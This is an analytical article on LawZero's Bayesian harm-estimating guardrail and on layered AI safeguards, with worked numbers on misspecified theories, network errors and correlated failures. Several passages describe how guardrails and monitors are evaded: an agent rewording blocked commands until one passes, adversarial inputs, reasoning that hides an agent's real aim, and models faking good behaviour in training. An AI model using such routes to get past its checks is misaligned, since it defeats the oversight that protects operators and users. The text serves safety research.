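Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator, where the vehicle's software doesn't use a language model. ProbGuard's earliest warning came 38.7 seconds before a collision, but the setting that produced it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. Only one of the settings they tested gave no false alarms. At that setting, the longest warning time was 15.8 seconds, and in three of the seven dangerous scenarios the warning time was less than one second.

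ProbGuard has a statistical guarantee that the language-model forecasters lack. With enough recorded runs, its estimate of the probability of staying safe will be within a chosen margin of the true value, at a chosen confidence level. For a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Wang and colleagues used 30 for each task, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their results. They present the experiments as evidence that the monitor can be useful with much less data than the guarantee requires.

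In the household version, ProbGuard adds one to the count of every move that the expert considers possible, so that a move isn't treated as impossible just because nobody has recorded it. This gives the same estimates as a Bayesian average that starts with all sets of transition probabilities equally likely. But ProbGuard then calculates the risk from that single average chain, whereas the cautious bound would compare the risk under different plausible chains. Without that comparison, an operator can't tell from ProbGuard's output when a low estimate is based on very little data.

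The guarantee also does not cover whether the expert's list of conditions is complete. A ProbGuard model of the office agent might record whether the drive is full and whether the agent is deleting files, but not whether the archive works. More recorded runs would then give a more precise average over offices with working and broken archives, but would not help the guardrail distinguish between the two.

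## Can harm estimates be trusted on rare and unfamiliar actions?

If every theory a guardrail uses leaves out something that matters, more data of the same kind won't supply it. A learned guardrail can also be wrong because its network only approximates the posterior and because the agent chooses which actions the network has to evaluate. These errors are hardest to find on rare and unfamiliar actions, because there are few records to check the estimates against.

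### No true theory among the candidates

Suppose another department's software reads the old logs in the last week of each quarter. Deleting logs always does harm in that week and never in any other. The guardrail has two theories, neither of which depends on the date. Under one, every deletion has a 1% chance of doing harm, and under the other, 8%. If the agent deletes logs equally often all year, one deletion in 13, or 7.7%, does harm. Starting from equal weights, the odds would typically reach about 10,000 to 1 in favor of the 8% theory after 100 deletions.

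The guardrail would then return 8% every week, including the week when the true probability is 100%. With a 10% threshold, it would never block a deletion. The cautious bound doesn't help, because the highest probability either theory gives is also 8%. Taking a maximum protects against giving the right theory too little weight, but here no theory predicts the danger. The estimate would also pass a calibration test, since 8% is close to the share of deletions that do harm.

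Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, review what happens in general. As data accumulate, the posterior normally settles on the theory closest to the truth, where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_{y} P_{\text{true}}(y) \ln \frac{P_{\text{true}}(y)}{P_{\text{theory}}(y)}$$

The sum runs over all possible observations $y$. Bengio and colleagues note that a weaker form of their convergence result for independent data still holds, with the closest theories in place of the true one. The guarantee about harm no longer holds, because the closest theory may underestimate the risk.

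A theory's closeness to the truth is measured across all the data, so a rare danger hardly affects it. Suppose one record in a million involves a command that always does harm, and a theory gives that harm a probability of 1%. This mistake adds about 0.000005 to the theory's distance from the truth. Any slightly larger advantage on the other 999,999 records would outweigh it.

A developer might add a catch-all theory in which something else is going on and the action is dangerous, but this theory must also assign probabilities to the data. If its predictions are vague, it quickly loses weight to a specific theory that is false but fits ordinary records well, and it may drop out of the plausible set. If its predictions match those of the best competing theory, the data can never rule it out, and the cautious bound blocks every action.

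### Errors in the trained network

Even with the right theories, the network may give them the wrong weights. In the archive example, each theory should have a weight of 50% given the stale file, which makes the probability of harm 30.5%. If the network instead gave 95% to the theory that the archive works, it would estimate the probability of harm at about 4%, and a guardrail with a 10% threshold would allow the deletion.

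Most measurements of this error come from science, where researchers train networks on simulated data to infer the properties of stars, cells or epidemics. They usually check coverage, which is how often a network's intervals contain the true value. If its 90% intervals do so much less than 90% of the time, the network is overconfident. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida et al., 2026) addresses overconfidence in networks trained on too few simulations. Its method trains the network against the worst case among datasets close to the simulated one, which consistently improved coverage on standard test problems.

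A model can make accurate estimates and still understate its uncertainty. Akbari (2026), in *Misspecification in amortized X-ray spectral inference*, trained networks to infer five properties of an X-ray source from its spectrum. One network's central estimates tracked the true values well and passed every check of their accuracy, yet its 90% intervals contained the truth only 76% of the time. Four retrained versions came much closer to 90%, so the fault lay in that one training run.

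Training can also produce well-calibrated estimates, as *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026) reports for all 16 properties of a pair of stars. Developers can test calibration before deployment, at least where they have a simulator, because they know the true answer to every simulated case.

Passing the test isn't enough, though. Laplante and colleagues point out that a network that ignores the data and always returns the prior has perfect coverage. In the archive example, this network would return 6.9% for every office, which would be calibrated across all simulated offices but would ignore the stale file.

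The cautious bound is more sensitive to these errors than the average. A guardrail might approximate it by sampling 50 theories from the network and using the one that predicts the most harm. If the dangerous theory has 2% of the weight, the sample will miss it 36% of the time. If the network wrongly gives it only 0.2%, that rises to 90%. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the same weakness in forecasting, where samples from an approximate posterior that is too narrow are too alike, so their disagreement understates the uncertainty.

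### Questions unlike the training data

Training constrains a network's answers only on the kind of data it has seen. If a developer trains the guardrail on simulated offices that all run their own archives, and the company then moves its archive to an outside supplier, the network will still return a number, but that number may not show that the situation is new. Kelly and colleagues make the same point about scientific networks. Low error on held-out simulations suggests that a network will do well on further simulations, but it doesn't guarantee good answers if reality differs substantially from the simulator.

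In *A Calibration Audit of a Gaia XP White-Dwarf Main-Sequence Binary Catalog*, Akbari (2026) measured how quickly such a network fails. The network infers how much of a star's light comes from a white dwarf companion, along with five other properties. White dwarfs add blue light to the spectrum. Akbari added more blue light to imitate an instrument error missing from the training simulations.

| Unmodeled excess of blue light | Coverage of 90% intervals, average of all six properties | Coverage for the companion's share of the light |
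|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% |
| 2% | 85% | 79% |
| 5% | 80% | 47% |
| 10% | 70% | 8% |
| 20% | 60% | 0.2% |

A perfectly calibrated network would score about 88% here because the test uses a limited number of samples. The error mainly affects estimates of the property astronomers most want to know, because it looks like evidence of a companion. A harm estimate could fail in the same way if something the developer hadn't modeled looked like evidence of safety, such as a script that updates the archive's file dates without copying any files. The larger excesses are stress tests, well above the roughly 2% error that may remain in the corrected spectra. At 2%, average coverage falls only slightly.

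In the X-ray study, Akbari tested several checks that could warn an operator when a case is unlike the network's training data. The best one ranked a spectrum with an unmodeled emission line as more unusual than a clean spectrum 97% of the time. But no check did better than chance on a 3% error in the detector's energy scale, because the model could fit the distorted spectrum by slightly changing its other properties. That error also did little damage, shifting one estimate by at most about a tenth of its stated uncertainty.

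An undetected error could matter more for a guardrail. A theory that is wrong only about harm can predict all the ordinary data correctly, so it would pass checks that compare a model's predictions with observed data.

Developers can include a suspected error in the training simulations. Akbari did this with the energy scale, but the bias remained because the spectra contained almost no information about the size of the error. Another approach is to limit the influence of odd data points. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues, 2026) shows that outliers making up 10% of the data can severely distort a standard method's results, and proves that its own method resists outliers by giving extreme observations less weight. This suits data from faulty instruments, but a guardrail would have to use it carefully because the odd record may be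 the only sign of danger, like the stale file in the archive.

### An agent that keeps trying

An agent doesn't propose actions at random. It may keep rewording a blocked command until the guardrail allows one, even if it doesn't intend harm. If a harmful command can be written in 1,000 ways, and the guardrail has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of underrating each version badly enough to allow it, there is a 63% chance that at least one version gets through. The 2024 bound covers all actions at once, but only if the guardrail has the exact posterior.

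Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, searched for inputs that would mislead an amortized posterior. They trained networks on 100,000 simulations for each of several tasks, then made tiny changes to 10,000 new observations, choosing each change to shift the network's answer as far as possible. On every task except a simple linear one, these changes had an effect several orders of magnitude larger than random changes of the same size. In one example, a voltage recording from a neuron had a single spike, but after a barely visible change to the recording, the network's answer implied two spikes.

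A small change in the data can legitimately change the posterior, but that doesn't explain these results. The new answer didn't fit the neuron's altered recording, because that recording still had one spike. Attacks on different networks for the same task also differed greatly, which suggests they exploited flaws in the individual networks, but averaging several networks barely helped.

A change to the training did help. For a small change $\delta$ to the data $x$, the shift in the network's posterior $q$ is approximately

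$$D\big(q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x+\delta)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} I_x\,\delta$$

where the matrix $I_x$, known as the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the answer is to each part of the data. Gloeckler and colleagues added a penalty on this sensitivity. The networks then resisted attacks much better, with only a small loss of accuracy on unaltered data over a range of penalty strengths. Training took about four times as long, and the posteriors became wider. In a guardrail that used the cautious bound, wider posteriors would probably mean more blocked actions.

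A more exact posterior may not solve the problem either. Earlier researchers had claimed that Bayesian neural networks, in which each theory is one setting of the network's weights, inherently resist adversarial attacks. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found in *Attacking Bayes* that these networks are highly vulnerable, even with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that approximates the posterior unusually well. Attacks also worked against systems that used the network's uncertainty to detect tampering.

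These attacks are more powerful than an ordinary agent's retries. Gloeckler and colleagues calculated each change using the network's internals, whereas an agent usually learns only whether the guardrail blocked its action and perhaps why. An agent could still learn a lot from thousands of blocks, particularly if developers trained it with the guardrail on and rewarded it for finishing tasks.

### The wrong definition of harm

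A guardrail can accurately estimate the probability of the wrong event. Suppose the company defines harm as someone reporting a missing file within 90 days, but the auditors arrive after 180 days. A careful estimate might put the chance of a report at 2%, while the chance that the auditors will need a deleted file is 60%. Later data on reports would confirm the 2% estimate without revealing the larger risk.

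Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping several interpretations of a safety rule and giving each a probability. With 70% on the 90-day definition and 30% on one that includes the auditors, the average harm probability is 19.4% and the cautious bound is 60%. Either figure would block the deletion at a 10% threshold. This works only if the list includes the right interpretation. Incident reports can't settle which interpretation is right, because that depends on what the company wants.

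The records also have to be trustworthy. The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues requires that nobody has selected the training data adversarially. Agents now write many of the logs, messages and reports that a company would use to learn about harm, so a developer would have to check this condition repeatedly.

### What carries over from scientific simulators

Nearly all of this evidence on amortized posteriors comes from simulators with a fixed set of numerical unknowns, often only a few. LawZero's Predictor would answer questions in ordinary language and learn from real records, so the percentages in Akbari's studies are weak evidence of how often it would be wrong.

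The difference partly favors LawZero. A network trained on a wide range of text should encounter fewer completely new situations than one trained on a single simulator. But astronomers can test their networks against simulated stars whose properties they know exactly, while nobody has a simulator that covers everything an office agent might damage. A tiny change to a command is also harder to define, since one extra character can turn a harmless deletion into a disastrous one.

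The causes of error should carry over to other settings better than the numbers do. A network that fits familiar data well can still be wrong on unfamiliar data, whether its inputs are spectra or sentences. Kelly and colleagues found that two neural methods reacted very differently to the same false model, even within one simple simulated example. The network that estimated the posterior directly gave a sensible answer, while the one that estimated the probability of the data gave an extreme value. They conclude that the behavior of such methods is hard to predict.

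Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that a network's quick answers may be incoherent and brittle outside its training data. They expect the Explainer's slower reasoning to generalize better, but have not published a test of this.

### Classifiers on unfamiliar harm

Safety classifiers have many of the same weaknesses, as the poor calibration of guard models under jailbreaks and Llama Guard 3's lower catch rate in Ray's AgentDojo test showed. An average can also conceal a failure on a new category. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts $n$ predictions into bins by their stated probability and compares each bin with what happened:

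$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed harm rate}_b - \text{stated probability}_b\,\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. Suppose a guardrail gives each of 100,000 actions a 0.5% probability of harm. That matches the harm rate for 99,000 familiar actions, but the other 1,000 belong to a new category in which 20% do harm. The overall harm rate is 0.695%, so the calibration error is only about 0.2 percentage points, even though the guardrail underestimates the new category's harm rate by a factor of 40. Rescaling the scores can't fix this, because every action has the same score. The guardrail needs information that distinguishes the new category from the rest.

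In theory, a Bayesian guardrail handles unfamiliar actions better than an ordinary classifier. If the data contain no information about an action's harm, the exact posterior equals the prior, and a developer can choose a prior that makes the guardrail block such actions. An ordinary classifier has no such default and may confidently give an unfamiliar action a low harm score. But a network trained to approximate the posterior has to learn when to fall back on the prior, and its training data include few examples of the strangest actions.

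*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compared Bayesian and other methods on seven engineering datasets. On data like the training data, conformal methods, which can also certify an ordinary classifier, came close to their target coverage on every dataset. Neural Bayesian methods and ensembles came nearly as close, but without a guarantee. Coverage declined under a mild shift and collapsed under a severe one, where no method that made a prediction for every case met its target. The methods predicted engineering quantities rather than harm, but the results give little reason to expect a Bayesian method to stay reliable on unfamiliar data just because it is Bayesian.

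One practical advantage of classifiers is that developers can retrain them for a new category as soon as somebody identifies it. With a Bayesian guardrail, they might first have to work out whether the error came from the theories, the network or the definition of harm.

### What trials without harm can show

Suppose a guardrail has allowed $n$ similar and independent actions, and none did harm. If each had a probability $p$ of doing harm, the chance of seeing no harm at all would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest risk that the record leaves reasonably open, the 95% upper limit:

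$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand harmless deletions show only that the risk of harm per deletion is probably below 0.3%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million harmless deletions. Minor variations on ten test scenarios don't count as thousands of independent trials. A limit estimated from ordinary use also doesn't apply to an agent that is searching for a way around the guardrail.

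A guardrail allows an action when it estimates a low probability of harm, and the same arithmetic makes low probabilities the hardest to check. Under LawZero's blocking rule, an increase from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts as significant. To rule out the higher figure by direct observation, a developer would need about 300,000 comparable cases without harm.

Bayesian methods can return much smaller numbers from the same record, but most of the difference comes from the prior. Suppose that under one theory, which has 99% of the weight, the risk of harm is one in a million, and under another, which has 1%, it is one in 1,000. After 1,000 harmless trials, the average risk falls from about 11 in a million to about 5 in a million. The trials alone support only an upper limit of 3,000 in a million. If the developer gave the riskier theory too little weight at the start, the final estimate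 will be too low.

A world model can better estimate the chance of a rare event by breaking it into more common ones. Suppose the archive fails on one night in 1,000, and somebody needs the deleted logs after one deletion in 100. If these are independent, the chance of losing a needed log is one in 100,000. Several thousand observations would be too few to estimate that chance directly, but they could give reasonable estimates of both parts. This gives the world model an advantage over a classifier that learns only from recorded losses. But if the company tends to replace its archive system just before an audit, half the failures might come when somebody needs the logs. The true risk would then be one in 2,000, or 50 times the estimate.

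*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to prove that a model has a small probability of giving a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The ordinary method is to sample $n$ answers and calculate limits on this probability from the number of harmful ones. If none are harmful, the lower limit is zero. The paper's upper limit in that case is about 3.7/$n$ instead of 3/$n$, because it uses a two-sided 95% interval.

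Their new method relies on the probability a language model assigns to every possible next token. All the possible answers form a tree, and multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that answer. The algorithm uses the model's internal activations to find the branches that seem most likely to turn harmful, then adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The total is a lower limit on the true probability of a harmful answer, even if the search misses most of the harmful answers.

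In one test, Nazeri and colleagues asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive. At one setting, ordinary sampling with 1,000 tokens put the probability of a harmful answer between zero and 4.9%. With the same number of tokens, the tree search proved that the probability was at least 0.00006%. At that rate, ten million such requests would produce about six harmful answers on average.

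The lower limit can show that a model isn't perfectly safe, but showing that it is safe enough requires the upper limit. The lower limit is also only as reliable as the test for harm, which in this experiment counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. For an agent, the method could bound the chance of writing a particular delete command, but not the chance that the command destroys the only copy of a file, because nobody knows the exact probabilities of events outside the model.

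### Which failures are visible

A false block usually shows up at once because it stops a user or an agent from continuing, but a miss often looks the same as correctly allowing a harmless action.

| Layer | Failure | Visible when it happens? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model answers a disguised harmful request | Only if another layer or a person reads the exchange |
| Refusal training | The model refuses a harmless request | Yes, to the user |
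| Safety classifier | A new category of harm gets a low score | No, the score looks like any other low score |
| Safety classifier | A harmless request gets a high score | Usually, because the user gets a refusal or an older model's answer |
| Monitor | It treats a vague request as permission for a destructive action | Seldom before the damage |
| Monitor that reads reasoning | The agent's written reasoning leaves out its real aim | No, unless the action itself looks suspicious |
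| Predictive guardrail without Bayesian estimates | The forecast omits a delayed consequence | No, only when the consequence arrives and someone notices |
| Bayesian guardrail | No theory is true | Sometimes, if the theories also predict ordinary data badly |
| Bayesian guardrail | The network departs from the posterior | Not in a single case, though tests with known answers can reveal it beforehand |
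| Bayesian guardrail | The action is unlike the training data | Sometimes, if a check for unfamiliar inputs detects it |
| Bayesian guardrail | The agent finds an action that the network underrates | No, though a run of blocked attempts may give a warning |
| Bayesian guardrail | The definition of harm is wrong | No, and later records may appear to confirm the estimate |
| Bayesian guardrail with a cautious bound | Some plausible theory predicts harm from almost everything | Yes, because the agent can do very little |

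## Do the layers fail independently?

Any layer can miss a harmful action without anyone noticing, so developers rarely rely on just one. If the office agent's delete command gets past a classifier, a monitor may still stop it, and a harm estimator might stop it if the monitor fails too. Each extra layer adds less safety if it tends to miss the same actions as the others.

### The case for combining them

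Classifiers take little compute to run and are good at recognizing predefined categories of harm. Monitors can compare an agent's actions with what the user asked for. Neither is well suited to catching an action that fits no known category, has the user's approval and causes harm months later. A harm estimator might catch it, because its estimate would depend on the action's likely effects.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues compare layering safeguards to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against an infectious disease, since none of these works every time. For AI, they give the example of a safety-trained model surrounded by input filters, output filters and monitors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) also adopts defense in depth. It suggests that a non-agentic system such as Scientist AI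 could check an agent's proposed actions, and it calls for research on the joint success rate of combined safeguards.

Neither document is independent support for LawZero's guardrail. Bengio chaired the first and sat on the steering committee of the second, and neither reports a test of the guardrail.

LawZero wants to attach its guardrail to existing models, so the guardrail's value would depend on what those models' current safeguards miss. LawZero's co-president, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that the staff would celebrate if other models became so safe that LawZero's product was only 10% better and nobody bought it.

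### The arithmetic

Suppose two layers each miss 5% of harmful actions, and the system blocks an action if either layer objects. If the misses are independent, both layers miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of harmful actions. If the layers always miss the same actions, the figure stays at 5%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that check the same input:

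$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. With a correlation of 0.3, the two layers together miss 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475, or about 1.7%, which is nearly seven times the 0.25% they would miss if they failed independently. The second layer stops only about two-thirds of what the first one missed, compared with 95% if it were independent.

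A correlation of 0.3 can arise without any shared flaw, because some harmful actions are harder to recognize than others. Suppose 90% of harmful actions are easy and each layer misses 1% of them, while 10% are hard and each layer misses 41% of those. Each layer misses 5% overall. Even if the misses are independent within each group, both layers miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² of harmful actions, or again about 1.7%.

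The difference in risk between independent and correlated failures grows with more layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if their failures are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

Adding a second layer increases false blocks. If two layers independently stop 2% and 4% of harmless actions, together they stop 1 − 0.98 × 0.96, or about 5.9%. Overlap would reduce this total, to 4% if the second layer wrongly stopped everything that the first one did. With one harmful action in 10,000 and a 5% miss rate for each layer, about one flag in 210 from the first layer alone would be correct. The independent pair would catch more of the harmful actions, but only about one in 590 of its flags would be correct.

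### Measuring layers together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, used 560 actions that a guardrail should block to measure how often layers that check agents' actions fail together. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of layers | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
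|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts these results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P(\text{all miss})}{\ln g}$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. The two judges are worth about 1.3 independent layers, and the rules with one judge about 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. When Yang paired a DeepSeek model with each of the other four judges, the pairs were worth between 1.3 and 1.4 layers.

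A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it would add to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting requests for human review as misses, but they caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed. By the same count, the original rules caught about four times as many of the actions missed by three judges as a fourth judge did.

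The rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in an unfamiliar set about cloud services and related systems. On risky code collected by another team, their misses overlapped with the judges' misses much more than in the main test. In the main test, Yang found no sign of correlation between the rules and the judges but had too few cases to establish that they were independent. Nobody in the experiment was trying to evade the layers.

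The results also depend on what counts as a catch. One judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. A company with nobody to review the referrals should use the higher figure.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against attacks that adapted to each one. The safeguards' failures were correlated. However, two separate runs of the same attack on an unprotected model also had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that level. Much of the correlation between safeguards therefore seems to arise because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever safeguard is in place.

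Measurements of individual safeguards were also poor predictors of how the assembled system would perform. More attacks succeeded than predicted in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. The system also refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with a predicted 60%. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that one safeguard can change the text that the next one reads, so a developer has to test the whole system.

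### Why language models make the same mistakes

The overlap between Yang's judges fits wider evidence about language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

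These figures can't be used directly in the formula for joint misses. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, but the joint miss rate depends on how often both layers are wrong. If each layer must allow or block a harmful action, the only wrong answer is to allow it, so two layers that are both wrong always agree.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. A company could therefore improve both of its layers and gain little. Suppose better models cut each layer's miss rate from 10% to 5% but raise the correlation between the layers' misses from 0.2 to 0.5. The joint miss rate falls only from 2.8% to 2.6%.

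Taking a vote among models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A guardrail that blocks whenever any layer raises a warning would act on a correct warning from a single layer, which a majority vote would discard, but it would also act on every false alarm.

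Separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures, even when people do the work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because programmers with similar training made similar mistakes on the hard parts.

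### What a harm estimator would share with other layers

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, including Scientist AI, by asking which of seven conditions would make each one fail. The techniques closest to today's refusal training, which train a model on ratings from people or from other AI systems, share almost all their failure conditions. For example, they could all fail if a model learned to fake good behavior during training. In their table, Scientist AI has only one clear failure condition, that developers may not accept its costs or weaker performance, and two uncertain ones.

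On that analysis, Scientist AI would complement refusal training well. But Dung and Mai reached these judgments by argument rather than experiment, and they left out monitors. Their list also omits misspecified theories, errors in approximating the posterior and a wrong definition of harm. These are some of the most likely ways for a harm estimator to fail, and a classifier could share the wrong definition of harm.

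The most obvious thing the layers could share is a base model. LawZero's published design avoids this by training a new network from scratch. If LawZero fine-tuned a company's existing model, the estimator could inherit the same blind spots as a classifier built on that model. Yang's results suggest that switching to another company's model wouldn't remove the problem.

Even a new network would probably learn from much of the same text. Contextualization changes how the network treats a claim, but it doesn't add facts that nobody recorded. If no document mentions that another department's software reads the old logs, a classifier and a harm estimator could both miss the danger. The estimator might still do better by inferring from other records that something reads the logs every quarter.

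A shared definition of harm is harder to notice. If both layers count a missing file as harm only if someone reports it within 90 days, both will underestimate the loss that the auditors discover later, even if one of them was trained by Bayesian methods.

The layers may also rely on the same evidence. A script that updated the archive's file dates without copying any files would fool every layer that checks those dates. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), which proposes safety checks for AI that controls electricity grids, notes that earlier designs assume the monitor has access to the true state of the system. The paper's design adds an active probe to check the model of the grid. In the office, a program could restore one recent log from the archive and compare it with the original.

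*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) gives a similar example from particle physics. Sensors for flow, pressure or temperature can each reveal that a detector's cooling has failed, and a separate safety system can then cut the power. Using different kinds of sensor makes a shared failure less likely, though it doesn't rule one out.

### Ways to combine the layers

The simplest arrangement sends every action through every layer and blocks it if any layer flags it. The harm estimator may then catch what the other layers miss, but it has to run on every action, and its false blocks add to theirs.

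A system can save compute by running a fast classifier first and sending only the actions it flags to the estimator, which makes the final decision. Suppose the classifier flags 98% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones, and the estimator wrongly allows 5% of the harmful actions it sees and wrongly blocks 4% of the harmless ones. The false-block rate is only 0.1 × 0.04, or 0.4%, and the estimator runs on about a tenth of actions. But the miss rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%, which is higher than either layer's own rate. Anthropic's two-stage monitor for Claude Code also accepted more misses in return for fewer false blocks and less compute.

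Sending only suspicious actions to the estimator would also make it much less useful. Deleting old logs looks routine, so the classifier would probably give it a low score and the estimator would never evaluate it. A developer could instead send every action that is hard to undo, along with a random sample of the rest. Similarly, the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex checks actions that would go beyond the sandbox, even if they look harmless.

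An agent can take cautious steps while a slow estimator is still working. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) describes robots in which a fast check applies cautious adjustments while a slower one finishes reasoning about the situation. An office agent could move the logs to a holding folder while it waited for the estimator's answer. LawZero's design allows for this, because Bengio and colleagues let a withheld answer trigger a safe fallback.

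Developers could also train a fast classifier using harm estimates as labels. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones and found that the stronger models gained more when they differed more from the weaker ones. An estimator built in an unusual way might therefore provide useful labels. But the classifier would learn some of the estimator's mistakes, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence that an action was safe. A company that wants the estimator to be an independent check shouldn't use it to train the classifier.

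The estimator could instead audit the classifier by rechecking a sample of allowed actions overnight and sending disagreements to people for review. This wouldn't delay anyone and could reveal some of the classifier's misses. It would provide much less information about harmful actions that both missed.

A standard way to estimate that number comes from counting wildlife. If one layer finds $a$ harmful actions, the other finds $b$, and $c$ of these are the same, the estimated total is $ab/c$. Suppose there are 100 harmful actions, each layer finds 90, and both miss the same five. Together the layers find 95 different actions, 85 of which both find. The formula gives 90 × 90 / 85, or about 95.3, so the company would conclude that the layers had missed almost nothing. The method assumes that the layers are independent, which is what the company needs to check.

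Planted actions avoid this problem because the testers already know which ones are harmful. To show with 95% confidence that two layers together miss less than 0.25% of harmful actions, testers would need to plant about 1,200 harmful actions and find that at least one layer caught each of them. The planted actions would also have to resemble the harmful actions that occur in real use.

### The risk of false confidence

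Adding an untested layer could make a company less safe. Suppose its one layer misses 5% of harmful actions, and it adds a second with the same miss rate. The company multiplies the two rates, gets 0.25% and decides that its agents can safely take on ten times as much risky work. If the misses correlate at 0.3, the combined miss rate is about 1.7%, and about 17 harmful actions will get through for every five that did before.

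People may be especially likely to overtrust a Bayesian guardrail, because a precise probability backed by a theorem sounds more reliable than a classifier score. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* warns that people who oversee AI systems often trust them more than they should. Casper and Mindermann add that the alignment of AI overseers is unverified. They also caution against "safetywashing", in which developers justify work on safety grounds although it brings no net safety benefit.

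Even a highly correlated layer helps if it stops anything the others would have allowed, as long as the company keeps its other layers and its limits on agents unchanged. But a block can lead an agent to do something else harmful, as Ray's experiments showed, and sometimes doing nothing is more dangerous than acting. A company can safely check for false blocks by first running the new layer in the background, as Anthropic did with its classifiers for a month. It would then need a limited live trial to see how agents react to being blocked.

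This reply leaves out the cost. Forecasting guardrails have used up to six times as many tokens as unguarded agents, and the same money might buy a layer that is more independent of the others. In the log-file example, the company could keep everything an agent deletes in a separate store for a year, so the files could be recovered even if the classifier, the monitor and the harm estimator had all rated the deletion as safe.

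Such a store is no use once an agent has emailed a password to a stranger. The cost of a harm estimator is easier to justify for actions like that, which nobody can undo. To justify it, LawZero would need to take the harmful actions that a company's existing layers miss and show how many of them its guardrail would stop.
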